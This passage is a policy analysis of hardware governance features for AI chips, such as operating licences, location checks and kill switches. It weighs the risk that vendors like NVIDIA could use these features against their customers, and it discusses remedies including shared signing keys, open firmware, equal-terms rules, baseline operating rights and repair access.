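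Suppose a cloud company owns 10,000 chips and buys another 10,000 every year, and the vendor makes a profit of $20,000 on each. An unexpected renewal fee of $3,000 a year per chip would bring in $30 million a year. Losing the customer would cost the vendor $200 million a year in profit, so the fee is a mistake if it raises the chance of that by more than 15 percentage points. If a university had bought 100 chips with a one-off grant, the fee would bring in $300,000 a year, and the vendor would have few future sales to lose unless other customers heard about it and worried that they would be next.

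A fee that the vendor announces before the sale is less of a threat, since buyers can subtract it from what they are willing to pay for the chip. It could still be profitable if it rose with use, so that the heaviest users paid the most, as they did with IBM's punch cards.

### Would the law and the market allow it?

A legal requirement would give vendors a public reason to build the feature, and anti-circumvention law might stop owners from removing it. The router and tractor cases suggest that vendors may then lock more than the rule requires. But a rule against smuggling would not authorise vendors to charge a fee, and competition law would still apply to them, as it has to Deere.

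The Chip Security Act offers customers little protection on this point. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, described an early draft of the act as prohibiting features that could disable a chip without due process. The June 2026 version contains no such prohibition.

Competition is weak, though customers have some alternatives. According to 鲍's article *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, on a Chinese financial news site, Broadcom is developing specialised processors with Google, and AMD, which says it can offer better hardware than NVIDIA, has deals worth billions of dollars with AI labs and cloud companies. Moving to either kind of chip usually means converting programs written for CUDA. If the law required the same governance feature in every maker's chips, customers could not avoid it by switching, but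 a rival could promise in its contracts never to charge for it.

The requirement could also weaken competition. CSIS estimates that location checks would need 100 to 500 trusted servers around the world, costing $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. At the upper figure, a vendor that sells a million chips a year would pay $12.50 per chip, while a start-up that sells 10,000 would pay $1,250 per chip. This supports Vipra's concern about new competitors, though a server network shared by all vendors would remove most of the difference.

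### Reasons to doubt it

One reply is that vendors already have most of these powers, so they may have little need for another way to pressure customers. This argument is good for location checks and usage monitoring but weaker for operating licences, which would let a vendor stop chips already running.

NVIDIA has also publicly opposed kill switches. In NVIDIA's August 2025 post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake after selling the car. Reber pointed out that hospitals, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems use NVIDIA's chips, and argued that hackers could exploit a built-in switch. The post does not name the Chip Security Act, but Slashdot, in *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*, took it to be aimed at lawmakers like those behind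 the bill.

The post is some evidence that NVIDIA does not want this power, but it would not prevent NVIDIA from selling licences. In it, NVIDIA objects to controls that disable a chip without the user's knowledge and consent, but a customer who signs a licence agreement knows about the controls and has consented to them. NVIDIA also contrasts kill switches with optional software that the user controls. It later required cloud companies outside the United States to run Fleet Intelligence. This did not contradict its position on kill switches, because the software is not known to be able to disable a chip. But the software is no longer optional for those companies, and a blog post gives customers no right to hold NVIDIA to its earlier position.

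Buyers' distrust of remote control is probably a stronger restraint. CSIS reports that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland reconsidered buying the American F-35 fighter jet, partly because they worried that the US could control it through its software. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. NVIDIA denied that there were any. CSIS also cites the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device that gave the US government a way to read the communications it encrypted. European and Asian firms responded by advertising more private alternatives.

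These buyers mainly fear governments. A foreign cloud company might accept a lock that enforces a licence fee, even if it would never accept one that enforces American policy. But if NVIDIA could disable a chip because its owner had not paid, the US government could order NVIDIA to disable it for other reasons. A vendor that introduced licences purely to make money would therefore still lose sales to customers who worry about the US government.

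The largest buyers have the most influence. Amazon, Microsoft and Google design some of their own hardware, and their future orders are worth far more to NVIDIA than any fee it could charge on chips they already have. They could insist on contracts that fix the price of renewals or remove the licence requirement.

### Customers with less protection

Such contracts would protect only the companies that signed them. The Supreme Court noted in the Kodak case that a maker can treat some customers better than others. Operating licences would make this easy because the vendor could set the terms for each chip.

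| Customer | Bargaining power | Ability to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Largest cloud companies | High, because of their future orders | Fairly good; they design some of their own chips |
| Small cloud companies | Low while chips are scarce | Limited, since many of their customers want CUDA |
| Universities | Low, since most buy rarely | Limited by budgets and existing programs |
| Buyers of used chips | Almost none | They can resell, but only at a price that reflects the restriction |

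Small cloud companies are already in a weak position, because one that refuses NVIDIA's reported request for a customer list may have no chips to rent out. A university has less to fear from supply delays, but it may run the same machine for years after the grant that paid for it ends. If a licence fee rose in the fourth year, the university might have no budget to pay it.

Buyers of used chips would be the most exposed to commercial locks, because the vendor earns nothing from the sale and has no contract with them. Universities and small companies are likely to want cheaper used hardware, so restrictions on resale could affect them in particular.

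### The competition inquiries into NVIDIA

Competition authorities could protect customers who cannot protect themselves. The US Justice Department has been investigating NVIDIA for several years, under both President Biden and President Trump. The investigation covers NVIDIA's acquisitions, its stakes in other companies and how it sells chips, including whether it has pressured buyers (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). France is conducting a separate antitrust investigation.

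According to 鲍, officials want to know whether NVIDIA has offered customers more chips if they also buy its networking equipment and Groq processors. That would resemble IBM's old punch-card requirement. NVIDIA would not need a technical lock to do this, because the chip shortage gives it enough leverage.

Officials are also examining several deals:

- In December 2025 NVIDIA licensed technology from Groq, a start-up that designs AI chips, and hired several of its executives. Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) puts the deal at $17 billion, and Stan at $20 billion. The department is investigating whether NVIDIA chose this arrangement to avoid antitrust scrutiny and has sent it a formal request for information. NVIDIA says the deal promotes innovation and benefits consumers.
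- In September 2026 NVIDIA agreed to buy Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, for about $12.9 billion. Officials have asked whether NVIDIA could use the site to harm rivals. By 29 October the department had neither publicly challenged the purchase nor announced a "second request", the next stage of a merger review, according to 方 (2026), in *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭*.
- The department has also reviewed NVIDIA's purchases of SchedMD, whose software schedules work on supercomputers, and Run:ai, whose software helps companies use AI chips more efficiently.

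In November, *Semafor* reported three Justice Department proceedings that could concern NVIDIA, one of them an antitrust investigation (Seyfferth, 2026). Ukrainian National News reported on 6 December that the department was looking at NVIDIA's activities and partnerships rather than possible crimes, and that the company was ready to cooperate.

The department is not known to have accused NVIDIA of breaking the law, and an investigation may end without a lawsuit. None of the reported questions is about governance features. The investigation may still make NVIDIA more careful, because a new fee on chips that customers already own would be useful evidence in an antitrust case. But antitrust cases are slow, and a small cloud company that lost its licences could go bankrupt long before a court ruled. Customers would therefore need protections that worked from the day they bought the chips.

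### How the designers would prevent abuse of power

The sealed guarantee processor would give whoever set its rules more power than any other proposal would. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) acknowledge that the governments controlling it could use it to advance their own interests. They propose limiting the system to genuine threats to international security, keeping enforcement features out of personal devices, and requiring several states to agree before a rule could change. They would also have states write protections into national law or even constitutions.

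They argue that governments would adopt such a system only if they came to see AI as about as dangerous as nuclear technology. Such governments would impose some oversight anyway, and the guarantee processor could make that oversight more private and less dependent on a single country.

Aarne and Petrie are concerned mainly with states, but they mention that large multinational companies might have enough leverage to negotiate a vote on the rules. They also warn that a group with enough votes could slow down a type of chip or AI model used mainly by one country. A chip vendor with a vote might similarly favour rules that happened to slow its rivals' products. Still, several of Aarne and Petrie's protections against governments would also work against vendors.

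The simplest safeguard is to build features that can report on a chip but cannot stop it. A vendor could not then charge for permission to compute, because the chip would run without permission. Aarne and Petrie note that under an agreement based only on verification, owners would know what they were being asked to prove and could refuse.

The drawback is that a smuggler could refuse too. The authorities would notice that a chip had stopped responding but could not disable it. CSIS adds that a missing response is poor evidence of smuggling, because large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once and some data centers have no internet connection. A vendor could still punish a customer for refusing in other ways, such as selling it fewer chips.

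### Signing keys held outside the vendor

A chip can enforce rules without giving the vendor sole control over changing them. In the basic design that Aarne and Petrie describe, the manufacturer builds several approvers' public keys into the guarantee processor during assembly. The processor accepts new firmware only if every approver has signed it. A variant requires signatures from *k* of *n* key holders.

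Preventing commercial misuse would require most of the keys to belong to organisations with no stake in chip sales. If the vendor and four such organisations each held one key and the chip required three signatures, the vendor could not add a licence fee by itself or block a change that three others supported.

This would also make the signing system harder to attack, because a thief would need three keys instead of one. But urgent security fixes would have to wait for three organisations to check and sign them. If old firmware expired before the organisations agreed on its replacement, every chip could lock down.

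Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a smaller number of approvers extend the life of the current firmware. But an approver could then publicly agree to a stricter rule and secretly extend the old version for its own chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest having the chips prove which version they are running. The approvers' signing devices could also number each signature, so nobody could sign two conflicting versions.

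Shared keys could fail for less technical reasons. The vendor would probably still write most of the firmware, so it could delay a change by not writing it. The other key holders might sign whatever the vendor sent them because they lacked the staff to check it. If the rule covered only the guarantee processor, the vendor could put a commercial lock in the AI chip's own firmware.

Operating licences need a different arrangement, because the danger here is that the key holder will refuse to sign. Aarne and Petrie propose that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough, so a chip would stop only if all of them refused. If a vendor were one of five independent issuers, it could not demand a fee, because its customer could go to another. But a smuggler would also need only one careless issuer. If each of the five independently had a 2% chance of wrongly licensing a smuggled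 chip, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%.

### Rules limited to named purposes

To prevent function creep, a law could let vendors use location data to detect smuggling but forbid them to use it to set prices, choose customers or decide who may buy a used chip. Customers could claim fixed damages for each violation, just as companies can already have to pay fixed damages for misusing the copy-protection signal in video recorders.

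A law limiting the purpose of governance features would need careful wording. The Chip Security Act's provision on future protections refers to preventing "unauthorized use", and a vendor might argue that this includes any use its own licence forbids. But with a narrow purpose, a government would have to change the law before using the features against a new threat.

The main weakness is that a customer who receives a high quote usually cannot tell whether the vendor used location data to set it. It would be safer for the vendor never to have the data. An independent body could run the location servers and tell the vendor only what the vendor needed to comply with export rules. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), the original proposal for guarantee processors, goes further. The chip would send nothing out without the owner's permission and review, and it should be able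 to work in a data center with no outside connection.

Designers could also try to build the limit into the chip, through rules about what future rules may contain. Aarne and Petrie consider this difficult, because nobody knows how to express an idea like "do not disadvantage particular states" precisely enough for a computer. A ban on rules that disadvantage particular customers would be just as hard to write. It would be easier to build a chip whose rules can only become more permissive. In the simplest version, the chip never forces an update, so owners install only the ones they want. This would stop a vendor from adding restrictions after the sale, but it would also stop a regulator from tightening a rule or making owners fix a security flaw.

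### Equal terms, for second owners too

A vendor could still discriminate within a permitted purpose, for example by renewing licences slowly for customers who also bought AMD's chips. An equal-terms rule would require the issuer to grant a licence to every customer who met published conditions, within a fixed time and at the same price. The price should be zero or close to the cost of issuing the licence, because otherwise the vendor could comply by charging everyone the same high fee.

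Region locking would make it harder to discriminate between customers. Aarne and Petrie observe that the owner of the approved servers could decide where chips may run but could not choose among individual chips. This limit would not fully protect a small cloud company whose only data center was far from everyone else's.

Requiring equal terms would make it harder to refuse a customer on suspicion alone, and smugglers could study the published conditions to learn how to meet them. The issuer could keep the power to suspend a licence briefly, provided it gave reasons to an independent reviewer. The requirement would also not address discrimination in prices, delivery dates or the number of chips a customer may buy. The Justice Department's questions about allocations concern that kind of leverage.

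A chip's licence should stay with the chip when it is resold. The buyer would register the purchase, and the licence would continue unless the buyer was on a list of forbidden customers or in a forbidden country. The vendor could then no longer make a used chip worthless by refusing to renew its licence. The transfer also shouldn't depend on the seller remembering to release the chip, since many phones are scrapped because their owners forgot to turn off Activation Lock.

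Smugglers often obtain chips through intermediaries, so transferring a licence to a new owner without any check would defeat much of its purpose. An agency or independent registry could do the check instead of the vendor, and if the check ran past a deadline, the chip would keep running while it continued. Even then, the vendor might discourage resale by denying second owners new drivers or technical support, so the equal-terms rule would have to cover those too.

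### Open firmware that owners can check

If the vendor published the firmware's source code, owners and outside experts could look for hidden fees, usage reports or limits on rival equipment. But they could not tell from the source code alone whether the chip was running it. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues suggest that owners could compile the updates themselves. If compiling the same code always produced identical firmware, an owner could compare the hash of their own copy with the hash that the key holders had signed.

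Open code would help attackers find flaws, but probably not by much in the cases that matter most. Rohlf expects a hostile state to extract and study the firmware anyway, and thinks no amount of disguise would provide real security. Aarne and Petrie expect a patient, open design process to produce safer chips than the usual commercial one, in which companies rush to release products before their competitors. They point to open security projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra. Openness could also help competition, because security features closely tied to one vendor's proprietary chip are hard for other makers to copy.

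However, an owner who finds code that enforces a fee still cannot remove it without the signing keys. Open firmware exposes abuse but does not stop it, so it works best when someone other than the vendor can refuse to sign the firmware. It also cannot reveal a lock built into the circuits, which are much harder for outsiders to inspect.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that countries that distrust each other could each supply a security processor for the same device, which would lock down if the two processors gave different results. They imagine this might raise the extra cost from 5% to 10% of the chip's price, or from $1,350 to $2,700 on a $27,000 chip. The design would prevent either side from secretly allowing forbidden work. But it would be a poor defence against a vendor that wanted to block a customer, because the vendor could lock the device using only its own processor.

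### A right to keep running if the vendor withdraws

Customers also need protection if the vendor closes, stops supporting an old chip or demands too much for a renewal. Aarne and Petrie propose that when a chip's firmware expires, the chip should fall back on a baseline set of rules, which they compare to a bill of rights. The chip could still run any program in a small enough cluster with slow enough outside connections. It might also be allowed to do certain approved work, such as running AI models that the authorities had found safe.

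The baseline would limit what a vendor could charge. Suppose a working chip is worth $9,000 a year to its owner and would still be worth $6,000 under the baseline. The owner would pay at most $3,000 a year for a full licence, whereas without the baseline the vendor could demand up to $9,000. A company that trained large models across thousands of chips would get much less protection than a university with one small cluster, which might lose almost nothing by refusing the licence.

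A hostile state could use the same right to run many small clusters and try to train a large model across them over slow connections. Aarne and Petrie also warn that a baseline would be technically very difficult to include in early versions, so the first customers might not have it.

A simpler option is escrow, in which the vendor deposits a copy of the licence key with an independent body. That body could issue licences if the vendor went bankrupt or stopped issuing them, but the copy would give thieves another target. Escrow also wouldn't protect customers from a vendor that stayed in business and raised its fee, unless the agreement treated an excessive increase as a refusal to supply. For chips too old to matter for security, the vendor could instead issue a final licence with no expiry date.

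### Lawful repair

A chip can have strict rules about computing without the vendor controlling every repair. Independent repairers could replace fans, power supplies and whole sealed enclosures if they had the same manuals, parts and pairing software as the vendor's technicians. That access would prevent the vendor from using a security feature to monopolise the aftermarket.

Repairs inside the enclosure are riskier, because anyone who can open it safely can also tamper with it. A licensed workshop could first erase the chip's keys, then make the repair and return the chip to an independent body for inspection and new keys. Any override could expire when the repair ended, as the EPA advised for tractors. Neither method is foolproof, since a dishonest workshop could hide a change from the inspectors.

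The vendor might also enclose more parts than security required, so that more repairs needed its approval. To prevent this, the key holders or a standards body would have to review the layout before the chip went on sale. Repairers would need legal protection as well. Colorado's repair law yields to federal law, so a federal chip security rule could take away owners' right to parts and tools unless it expressly protected repair.
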